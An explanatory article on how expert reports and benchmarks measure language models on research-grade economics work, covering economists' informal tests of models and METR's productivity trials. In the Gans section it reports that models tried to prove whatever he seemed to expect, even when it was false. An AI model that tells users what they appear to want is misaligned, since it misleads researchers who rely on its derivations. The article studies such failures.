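# Measuring AI Capability on Research-Grade Economics Tasks: Expert Reports and Benchmarks

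## What counts as research-grade economics, and the two ways of testing it

Economists use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to derive results, write code, clean data and draft papers. How well the models do this work matters to anyone deciding what to delegate to them or reading the resulting papers. The evidence comes from expert reports and benchmarks. An *expert report* is a specialist's account of how a model did on problems the specialist chose, without a fixed test or scoring rule. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a stated scoring rule, which testers give to several models under the same conditions.

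Expert reports and benchmarks both measure AI capability on *research-grade tasks*, the work a trained economist would do in the course of research. Most exam questions fall outside that definition because they state everything needed to answer them, and the examiner already knows the answer. In research, the economist often has to work out what information is missing, and nobody has the answer.

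### Seven tasks and how to check them

In *Research in the Time of AI*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides a project in economics or finance into eight stages, from the first idea to publication. For judging AI models, it is more useful to group tasks by how someone could check whether the result is right.

Proving a theorem is the clearest case. A standard theorem covers sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid: no bidder can do better than to bid what the object is worth to them. Suppose the object is worth *v* to a bidder and the highest rival bid is *b*. If *b* is below *v*, a bid of *v* wins and earns *v* − *b*, and no other bid earns more. If *b* is above *v*, winning would mean paying more than the object is worth, and a bid of *v* avoids that. A reader can check such a proof line by line, and a computer can check it if it is written in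 a formal language such as Lean. Simulation is a weaker check because thousands of random auctions might turn up a counterexample but cannot prove the theorem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for doing economic theory with language models, includes a method that pairs simulations with a second model instructed to break the first one's result. It also warns that a valid proof can be worthless as economics if its assumptions leave the mathematics without economic meaning. The auction theorem assumes that bidders' valuations do not depend on what the others know, which is reasonable for a painting to hang in the living room but much less so for an oil field.

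Finding an error in someone else's proof is a separate skill. Economists often prove that an equilibrium exists using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from a convex, closed and bounded set into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Suppose a paper applies the theorem to the numbers above 0 and up to 1, a set that is not closed because it lacks its endpoint 0. The step fails because the function that halves every number maps the set into itself but moves every point. One counterexample is enough to prove the error. A report of no errors is much harder to check, because the model may simply have missed one. Testers therefore need papers with established errors, and they need to count false alarms as well as correctly identified errors.

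Another research task is writing estimation code. Suppose one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not. A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in employment in the first state and subtracts the change in the second. The code is short, but it is easy to get wrong without noticing. If the data file marks a missing headcount as 9999, and the program treats this as a restaurant with 9,999 employees, the code will run without an error message and return a wrong number, which is called a *silent failure*. One good check is to generate artificial data with a known effect and see whether the code recovers it. This check would miss the 9999s unless the artificial data contained some, so somebody also has to look at the real file.

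Reproducing a published table means obtaining a study's results again from the same data. An economist reruns the analysis and compares, say, a coefficient of 0.042 with the one in print. Few checks take less work, but a mismatch may come from an error in the rerun or from original files that are incomplete or broken. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) therefore treats separately whether the materials reproduce the result and, when they do, whether the AI can reproduce it. *Replication* instead means testing the claim on new data, and *ReplicatorBench* (2026) uses the word in this sense.

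A study design has no answer key. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training course raises wages. People who sign up may be more ambitious than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups' wages is misleading. If the course had more applicants than places and the organisers held a lottery, the researcher can instead compare applicants who won a place with those who didn't. Experts can score this design or compare it with another. They can also check the facts it relies on, such as whether the lottery took place and whether wage records exist. Testing the design fully requires running the study, which may take years.

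Choosing a question is even harder to grade. An economist might have to decide whether to spend three years estimating the course's effect on wages or studying why so few eligible people apply. The direct test of that choice is whether the answer turns out to matter, which becomes clear only long afterwards. Testers therefore use proxies. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), for example, uses short research pitches, each labelled by tier. These labels reflect what a discipline rewarded, which may not be what was most worth asking.

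The last task is to write a whole paper. A model might start from public bus timetables and finish with a manuscript on whether a new route raised employment. Graders can rerun the code and read the argument. They can also compare papers in pairs and report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which they prefer one side's work. When there are too many papers for human referees, testers may use a *language-model judge*, a model that grades or compares the papers instead. A whole paper contains most of the other tasks, and an error in any of them, such as treating the missing-value code 9999 as real data, can invalidate the result however well the paper is written.

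### Production, verification and judgement

In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a November lecture at Emory University, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divided knowledge work into three parts: production (can we produce the output at all?), verification (is the output correct?) and judgement (was it what we wanted?).

Each of the seven tasks involves some production, some verification and some judgement. For the minimum-wage code, production is getting a program that runs, verification is finding the 9999s, and judgement is noticing that the researcher cared about hours worked, while the code counts jobs. The tasks differ in where the difficulty lies. Proofs, code and reproduced tables are mainly production, though they can be verified with some effort. Finding an error in a proof is verification. A study design takes some production and a good deal of judgement, choosing a question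 is nearly all judgement, and a whole paper is demanding in all three respects.

Ideas are easy to misplace on this scale because coming up with them involves both production and judgement. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *New tools for research in the age of AI* (2026), a set of slides for a summer conference, lists ideation with data cleaning and estimation among the tasks that models have made much quicker. *Research in the Time of AI* had listed knowing which questions matter among the skills that models did not replicate, "at least not yet". These claims are compatible, because a model can quickly produce fifty candidate questions and still lack the judgement to pick the one worth pursuing. A test that rewards producing the questions does not measure that judgement.

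### The model and what surrounds it

"The model" in a headline is usually shorthand for several things, and a change in any of them can change the result.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. Developers have the model attempt many problems and reward it for correct answers. Epoch AI, a research group, explained in early 2025 that this training works best where answers are easy to check, as with proofs that software can verify. This suggests that models will improve faster at proofs than at study design, and that a high score on proofs is weak evidence of skill at study design. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does, a setting called *reasoning effort*, so even a full model name doesn't specify how much reasoning was used. A *model generation* is a group of models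 that are released at about the same time and replace an earlier group.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it run code, read files, retry and decide when to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a calculator that improves a model's mathematics. A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together. The scaffold's effect can be large in econometrics, since a model that can run its own code can use the error message to try again, while a model without a scaffold submits its first draft.

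The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered a model's training data. If a journal prints a correction after that date, the model cannot have memorised it, although a model with web access might still look it up.

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data, and it inflates scores. Economics is exposed to it because many papers are online with their data and code. Removing exact copies is not enough, since test material also leaks into training as close paraphrase (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk.

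A *human baseline* is the score of qualified people on the same tasks under comparable conditions. Without one, readers can't tell whether a score of 60% is poor or better than most professors would get. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, asks testers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Practice falls far short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text, and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* concludes that many claims of "super-human" performance rest on comparisons too loose to support them.

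### What each kind of evidence records and omits

| | Expert report | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | The expert, often from current work | The test's designers |
| Number of attempts | Often unstated | Usually set in advance |
| Who graded | Usually the same expert, who knows which model answered | An answer key, a program, outside experts or a language-model judge |
| Model and settings | The model's name, often little more | Exact version and settings, if the testers follow good practice |
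| Failures | Those the expert mentions | Counted in the score, though transcripts may stay private |

The expert's freedom to choose is valuable because an economist can pose a problem from an unfinished paper, which no training data contain, and can recognise a good answer that is not in any answer key. But experts don't have to report every trial, and striking successes and absurd failures are more likely to reach readers than mediocre results. A collection of such reports therefore can't establish a success rate, because the total number of attempts is unknown.

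Benchmark designers also choose what to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading leads testers to favour tasks a machine can score. In economics, that favours coefficients over research questions. The network also advises testers to compare a language-model judge with human graders on a representative sample before relying on it.

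A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that tasks precise enough to score can also be trained for, which pushes scores above real ability. Scores can also be too low, because a rate limit or a badly built web page may make a model fail a task it could do. Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks whose transcripts people examine closely. Such trials resemble expert reports with better record-keeping. These trials can show what a model can do, but there are too few of them to rank one model against another.

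A benchmark's fixed procedure does not guarantee a complete public record either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record the model version, the company serving it, the prompts and all settings, and to keep full logs, including the judge's. The company matters because the same model may have materially different abilities when served by different companies. These are recent recommendations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

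### Once, reliably, or without help

People who say that a model "can do" a task may mean that it has done the task once, does it reliably, or does it without help, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Suppose a model proves a certain kind of lemma in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, a user who tries twenty times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one success. A user who succeeds can truthfully report that the model proved the lemma, but the next user who tries once will most likely fail. A single success in one attempt is therefore weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 5% significance level, it rules out only success rates below 5%, and even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of 75%.

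Benchmarks blur the same distinction when they report *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. The average success rate across attempts comes closer to measuring reliability. Some systems also generate several answers and submit the one they rate highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to several students working separately and then handing in only the best solution. This is a fair way to use a model, but it makes comparing the result with one student's work unfair.

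Reliability matters more when results are harder to check. One correct proof in twenty attempts is still useful if someone can identify it. But twenty runs of estimation code may produce twenty plausible numbers, and if nobody can tell which is right, an occasional success is nearly useless. Long tasks make the problem worse because errors can occur at every step. If a paper takes ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right in only about 35% of papers.

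Help is the hardest of the three to see from outside. *Steering* means hints from the user, intended or not, that lead a model towards the right answer. An economist who asks "are you sure about the third step?" has told the model where to look, and would probably not have asked if the step were fine. Some help is harmless. Kapoor and colleagues would let people clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, so long as they record when, why and how they stepped in. That rule would allow someone to reset a password for a data archive, but not to tell the model which control group to use. Selection is also help, because an economist who reads ten drafts and keeps the best one has done the verification, and probably some of the judgement, even without giving any hints.

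## Economists' informal reports, from o1 in 2024 to the models of 2026

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, reported on a reasoning model earlier than most economists. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published *Tyler Cowen* (2024), a short page featuring his praise. He says there that, as far as he can tell, the model has a good answer to any economics question, which he calls "really quite significant". In Marginal Revolution's *My video contribution to the new Strawberry release* (2024), he wrote that an OpenAI crew had filmed him and that o1 was "in the clear lead" in economic reasoning, among other kinds.

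Praise of that sort gives readers nothing to check, but the following month Cowen posted a question with the model's full reply in Marginal Revolution's *Ask ChatGPT o1-preview, fiscal theory of the price level edition*. An economist had once said that the fiscal theory of the price level becomes true only as governments approach insolvency, and Cowen asked o1-preview to explain why someone might think so.

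According to the theory, prices settle where the real value of government debt equals the present value of future primary surpluses (budget surpluses before interest payments). In symbols, *B*/*P* = PV(*S*), where *B* is the debt in money terms, *P* is the price level and *S* is the future primary surpluses. If a government owes 100 and its future surpluses are worth 80, prices have to rise by 25%, because 100/1.25 = 80. o1-preview pointed out that a solvent government can instead raise taxes or cut spending until the surpluses are worth 100, which leaves the central bank to determine prices. A government near insolvency can't do this, so prices have to adjust.

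o1-preview's answer is competent but incomplete. It describes the price level as the only thing left to adjust, although a government that can't pay may also default. The question was also easier than it looks, because Cowen had supplied the conclusion and the model only had to find an argument for it. Cowen closed by asking what percentage of professional economists would have given a better answer, but nobody tested a sample of economists on the original question.

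### A test of the wrong model

In December 2024 Cowen called o1 "a very good economist" and invited readers to stump it. Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, took up the challenge at Econlib in a post titled "Gell-Mann Amnesia and AI". He said at the top of the post that he couldn't find o1 and had used GPT-4o mini instead, which is a small, cheap, non-reasoning model.

Sumner asked what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if the price of oil rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on why the price rose. If demand increased, both quantities rise, and if supply fell, both fall. Ignoring why the price moved is an error economists call "reasoning from a price change," and GPT-4o mini made it. Even after a string of hints, it concluded that consumption would fall and production would rise, which is impossible in equilibrium.

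Within hours, readers had put the question to o1 and posted correct answers. One of them also tried o1-mini, a smaller model, which gave a wrong answer after a couple of seconds, while o1 took 16 seconds and got it right. Two people who both said they had tried "an o1 model" could therefore have reported opposite results. Sumner added an update to say that o1 passes. The model he had originally stumped was GPT-4o mini.

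Two readers also got good answers by naming the error in their prompts. One added a request to avoid the fallacy of reasoning from a price change, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model either, gave a perfect answer three times out of four and a good one the fourth time. The other found that Claude, Anthropic's model, got the question wrong but corrected itself when told what kind of mistake it was making.

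### Two marks for one essay

The other half of Sumner's post was about o1. Cowen had asked the model for an essay on why macroeconomists find inflation so hard to predict, and why this has led them to reject monetarism, which explains inflation by the quantity of money. Sumner concluded from the essay that "o1 is not a good economist".

Sumner disputed o1's claim that measures of the money supply were once dependable guides to inflation, saying they never were. o1 had also listed global supply chains and changes in union power among the causes of unpredictability, but he thought neither makes inflation any harder to predict than it was. It had left out the interest that central banks now pay on bank reserves, which he thought was a large part of the explanation. He also objected that it had muddled velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. Velocity is defined as nominal income divided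 by the money stock (*V* = *PY*/*M*), so a shift in velocity cannot explain a shift in the link between money and income.

In the Marginal Revolution post *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics*, Cowen replied that Sumner was grading the wrong question, since o1 had to explain why inflation is hard to predict today, not say whether it has become harder to predict. He thought interest on reserves had been a one-time problem for forecasters and that the research literature rightly plays it down. He concluded that "o1 beats both Sumner and Krugman" (Paul Krugman, the Nobel laureate).

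Sumner judged the answer by whether it was true, and Cowen by whether it reflected what the profession believes. The prompt asked about the views of "current macroeconomists", so Cowen's standard fits it better. But the point about velocity is a mistake under either standard, and Cowen did not address it. He had also set the question, praised the model beforehand and appeared in its launch material, and he then declared it the winner over one of the people he was arguing with. A fairer contest would have mixed o1's essay with a few by economists, removed the names and sent them all to macroeconomists with no stake in the result.

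One of Sumner's readers, Vaidas Urba, noticed a different problem: the prompt asked for an editorial with a predetermined conclusion. He had o1 argue both sides of a dispute about market monetarism, Sumner's school of thought, and then give a verdict. Sumner, the harshest critic in the exchange, rated this answer higher than the same model's earlier one. He said that he could do much better himself but that it was "better than you'd get from many econ students".

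### Gans's year with reasoning models

Joshua Gans, an economist who works mainly on theory, wanted a harder test than an essay. In December 2024 he discussed an old idea of his with o1-pro, a version of o1 that reasons for longer. The idea was that nobody would pay to invent a time machine, because anyone who went back to make a fortune would find that later travellers had got there first. Gans conjectured that the same argument protects the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect all available information.

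In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, Gans reports that the conversation took half an hour and that o1-pro then took five minutes to set up a model and prove the conjecture. He checked the proof and found it essentially correct. He edited o1-pro's draft and had a short paper after about an hour of work. *Economics Letters*, a journal for brief contributions, accepted it after one round of review. Before resubmitting, Gans asked o1-pro to check the paper, and it pointed out an omission that the referee had missed. The paper did not specify the date from which the traveller discounts future income.

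This report is much stronger evidence than a verdict on an essay, because a specialist checked the proof and an independent referee checked the paper. But it is one success on a small problem, and Gans supplied the question, the conjecture and the intuition behind it, while o1-pro produced the paper. Gans, o1-pro and the referee all seem to have missed a similar speculation about time travel that Marc Reinganum published in 1986. Someone sent Gans the link after the journal had accepted the paper.

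By the middle of 2025 Gans had six more papers at journals and two already published. *Working within Reason* describes the AI research assistant as "cheap, enthusiastic, bold and stochastically incompetent". When the algebra got hard, the models resorted to approximations. They also tried to prove whatever he seemed to expect, even when it was false, so he learned to hide his expectations from them. Few other reports by economists mention a defence against steering the models in this way. The tendency is also relevant to the time-travel proof, because Gans had told o1-pro what he expected and the conjecture happened to be right.

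He then spent the year working through his list of undeveloped ideas as fast as he could, letting AI do as much as possible and skipping the usual seminars and conversations with colleagues. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, Gans called the experiment "a failure". He had spent days at a time believing he had a result when he did not. Although he checked the derivations carefully, some of the papers he sent out made incomplete claims about equilibria. He usually went back and forth between the mathematics and the intuition, but this habit broke down when the models made the mathematics more general. Usually only one referee noticed. Gans adds that "there was always one", but he would not have heard about any errors that every referee missed.

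The second problem was the quality of the ideas. A theorist normally abandons a weak idea when the work gets hard. With AI the work got hard less often, so Gans finished papers about waiting at airports and leaving theatres, then learned from referees that they mattered little. He thought the newest models left o1-pro "well in the dust" but saw no sign that they were catching up with human judgement about what to work on.

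Gans's essays are unusually useful because they record failures as well as successes. But readers can't calculate a success rate from them, because Gans discarded "many" papers without saying how many. His impression that he became more productive is weaker evidence than the journal's decision, since experienced software developers in a controlled trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

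An expert's report is less informative when the expert cannot judge the output, as happened in one case in the same essay. Gans gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro a prompt that somebody else had used, and in 19 minutes and 10 seconds it produced an entire econometrics paper. He admitted he had no idea whether it was nonsense, so the only assessments of its quality came from two language models. In ChatGPT's assessment, the paper was not ready to publish. Gans also asked Gemini, Google's model, which rated the paper coherent and likely to be publishable if somebody implemented the method.

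### Furman's claims and Furman's papers

*AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) reports the views of Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama. In October 2026, Furman said that AI systems were more factually reliable than any human "if done properly", and "completely reliable" with fact-checking agents. If he were running the CEA again and had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI, he said he would choose the AI, "somewhat regretfully and sadly". He also said that the systems were still not as creative as the best humans.

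In August 2026, Furman built Paperwright, a scaffold around Claude that takes a topic and produces a finished paper. According to *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman 2026), Claude picks a question, reads the literature, gathers data, writes an analysis plan before seeing the results, runs the analysis, drafts the paper and sends it to simulated referees. It then checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. On a podcast recorded in November, *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman 2026), he said he had typed in one sentence about Britain's minimum wage that morning, and that the 90-page paper was ready three hours later, after he had taught a class and had lunch.

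Not all the prompts are that short. Furman prints them in full beside the papers, and the one for a study of data centres and electricity prices is a long, dense paragraph. It specifies the government files and estimators to use, suggests dating each data centre by the permits for its backup diesel generators, and asks for a theoretical model with at least three propositions. It also states that a precise null is a finding. Because a person wrote, or at least submitted, a prompt containing most of a good study design, the paper shows how well Claude carries out a detailed plan. The result was a null, with residential prices changing by −0.4 log points (roughly −0.4%) in the six years after a county's first data centre and a standard error of 0.7. A wider set of checks rules out only changes outside about −5% to +4.5%.

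The papers do not establish the claim about reliability either. Furman warns that nobody has verified them and that they may contain mistakes. Tracing each number to its source would catch an invented statistic, but not a comparison between the wrong counties. Somebody outside the project would have to check a sample of the output and count the errors to support "completely reliable". Furman had posted five papers by mid-November, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many runs there had been and how he chose among them.

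The remark about the 20 staff members drew most of the attention, and Irwin (2026) collected the responses in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said that presidents want to know how a jobs report fits their agenda and that AI is bad at reading the room, though he called himself "far from an AI expert". Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that junior staff, unlike models, go on to run institutions. Casey Mulligan, who had built AI tools at two federal offices, found that faster research raised demand for it, so his offices needed more economists.

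Only Bernstein's objection is about what AI can do, and it concerns politics more than analysis. Furman had already conceded that people would have to handle the meetings, the press and Congress. Neither Furman nor his critics showed whether AI writes better or worse memos than the staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026), he restated his claim more carefully, saying that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. He also estimated that AI under senior direction could do 95% of his own work as a junior staffer in the Clinton years. The other 5% included errands such as finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz. Furman knows that job firsthand, but the 95% is an estimate based on his memory of tasks from the 1990s and his impression of models in 2026, not a measurement.

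### When praise runs out

In December 2024, o1 had already received strong praise as "a very good economist". In Marginal Revolution's *Deep Research* (2025), published in February 2025, Cowen called the accuracy and clarity of OpenAI's new report-writing tool "stunning" but saw no signs of originality. After o3, the successor to o1, came out in April, he judged it to be artificial general intelligence, "seriously", in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), and dismissed benchmarks as a way to settle the question ("Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah"). A follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), described o3 as far better than humans "pretty much across the board". Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025) called GPT-5, released in August, "much better than o3, and that is saying something".

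Each of these judgements may have been right, but an economist can't use them to work out how much better GPT-5 was than o1 at economics, because the ratings had already reached the top of the scale. "Much better than o3" at least ranks two models, but Cowen asked each model different questions. The examples for o3 included the prose of the novelist Roberto Bolaño and the effect of trade policy on Knoxville, Tennessee, and those for GPT-5 included Irish coinage in 1724 and the food of northern Ghana.

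More modest descriptions also become less informative over time. Gans called his models research assistants in mid-2025. In January 2026, the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) described using ChatGPT as "an enthusiastic, but not fully polished, research assistant". By November, Furman was calling AI "an outstanding research assistant". The descriptions become more favorable, but the three writers had different tasks and different ideas of what an assistant should be able to do.

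A report can rank models if it compares them on the same thing and its scale has room for better ones. The mathematician Terence Tao gave such a report on o1 in September 2024, in a comment quoted by Willison (2024). He said working with o1 was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", whereas earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. A later model could be compared to a competent student or a good colleague. Gans made a similar comparison between two generations of Claude. He reported that the newer one, Claude 4 Opus, checked its work before showing it to him, a difference another user could look for.

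### What a posted success is worth

A reported success can be weak evidence of a model's ability when failed attempts go unreported. Suppose an economist gives a new model ten problems and writes a post if it solves any of them. A weak model that solves 10% of such problems fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the post appears 65% of the time. A better model that solves 40% fails all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, less than 1%, so the post appears 99% of the time. The post is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to appear with the better model. A reader who initially thought the two models equally likely should be 60% confident, after seeing the post, that the economist used the better one.

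If the economist instead names one problem in advance and the model solves it, the odds are 40 to 10, or 4 to 1, and the reader should be 80% confident. The table adds two cases in which the economist reports all ten results. It assumes that the problems are equally hard and that solving one does not change the chance of solving the others.

| What the reader learns | Chance with the 10% model | Chance with the 40% model | What it favours |
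|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success, number of tries unstated | 65% | 99% | The better model, 1.5 to 1 |
| One problem, named in advance, solved | 10% | 40% | The better model, 4 to 1 |
| One success and nine failures | 39% | 4% | The weaker model, almost 10 to 1 |
| Four successes and six failures | 1% | 25% | The better model, 22 to 1 |

The first and third rows can describe the same ten attempts. An economist who posts only the one success gives readers a slight reason to think the model is the better one, but posting the nine failures as well would give them good reason to think it is the weaker one.

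Selection also affects reports of failure. A sceptic who tries ten problems and posts if the model gets any of them wrong will almost certainly have something to post about either model, so the post doesn't help tell the two models apart. Cowen's invitation to stump o1 had the same weakness. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly and a hundred readers each try one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them stumps it.

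### Who gets to try the model first

Developers add a layer of selection by deciding who gets early access to a model. Cowen disclosed that he had early access to GPT-5. OpenAI also published a report on GPT-5 in science, which the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed on their podcast. Empiricrafting's *anecdotes from ai supercharged science* describes the report as a series of anecdotes from scientists using an early version. The scientists may have reported everything faithfully, but if a company invites people who already like its models, the first reports will still be favourable.

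In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the model's release in September 2026, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had got an advance look and sceptics had not, and added that early enthusiasm often cools. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, also has a position to defend. He had attacked Cowen personally in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, calling him the ultimate "AI Influencer". He nevertheless found GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive", and that praise carries more weight from a critic than it would from somebody in the launch video.

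### What an expert can see

Expert reports appear quickly. Cowen published a worked example within weeks of o1-preview's release, and Sumner's readers corrected his test the same evening. Building a good benchmark can take months, and a new generation of models may be out by then.

Informal reports are also useful because economists can choose their own problems. A benchmark could hardly have included Gans's conjecture about time travellers, which he came up with during the conversation, or the open econometrics question later given to GPT-6 Astra.

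Most importantly, an expert can find faults that nobody listed in advance. A grader using a marking scheme might have checked the derivations in Gans's later papers, as Gans himself had, and passed them. It took a referee who understood game theory to see that the equilibria were incomplete.

Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, drew attention to *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong, but the physicists then rechecked the human solutions and found the errors there.

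## Experts' estimates checked against measurement

Gans thought AI made him more productive, and Furman estimated that it could do 95% of the work he did as a junior staffer. Nobody timed either of them doing the same work without AI, so nobody knows how accurate they were. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has timed programmers working with and without AI, and also asked them to estimate the difference.

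### A coin flip for each task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

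METR measured the percentage change in completion time,

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. After the trial, it asked the developers how much time they thought AI had saved them. It also collected forecasts from 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists, most of them academics and PhD students.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
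|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

On average, the developers believed afterwards that AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by almost as much. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even if the true slowdown were only 2%, their average estimate would be off by 22 percentage points.

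The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. That is harder to observe, because a developer who fixes a bug in 80 minutes with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, by recording how long they spent on each task. But recalling the time spent on a recent task doesn't require imagining how long it would have taken under different conditions. METR could also check the times against screen recordings, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown.

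In recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, though nobody tested this explanation.

The economists were further off than the developers, despite having a detailed description of the trial and the chance to earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Their error is weaker evidence about self-reports, because they were predicting other people's work. They may also have reasoned sensibly from the studies available, most of which were favourable. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), for example, reported a 56% speed-up from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. But every programmer in that study did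 the same exercise, a basic web server in JavaScript, which resembles a great deal of training data. METR's developers were working on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not occur on small new projects or with unfamiliar code.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Models have also changed a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence of how AI affects developers now.

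METR tried to update the figure with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

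The problem was that a coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR (2026) also found that 30% to 50% of the participants were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to these problems. Timing had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

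A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the last three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up.

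Turning down paid work is a stronger signal than a favourable survey answer, because developers give up pay to do it. But it shows that they prefer working with AI, not that they work faster with it. Developers in the first trial also tended to keep using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average.

One way around the problem is to give every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

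### What surveys add

As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study with both survey answers and experimental results for the same people on the same measure, which was its own trial from early 2025. That trial's 39-point gap between participants' estimates and the measured results comes from 16 people using models that few would choose now.

Some evidence suggests that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 129 of them academics and PhD students, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more *valuable* their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Both answers could be right, since a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week for a project that didn't need one. MIT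 Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar gap in software, where developers with AI write much more code without a matching increase in new software releases.

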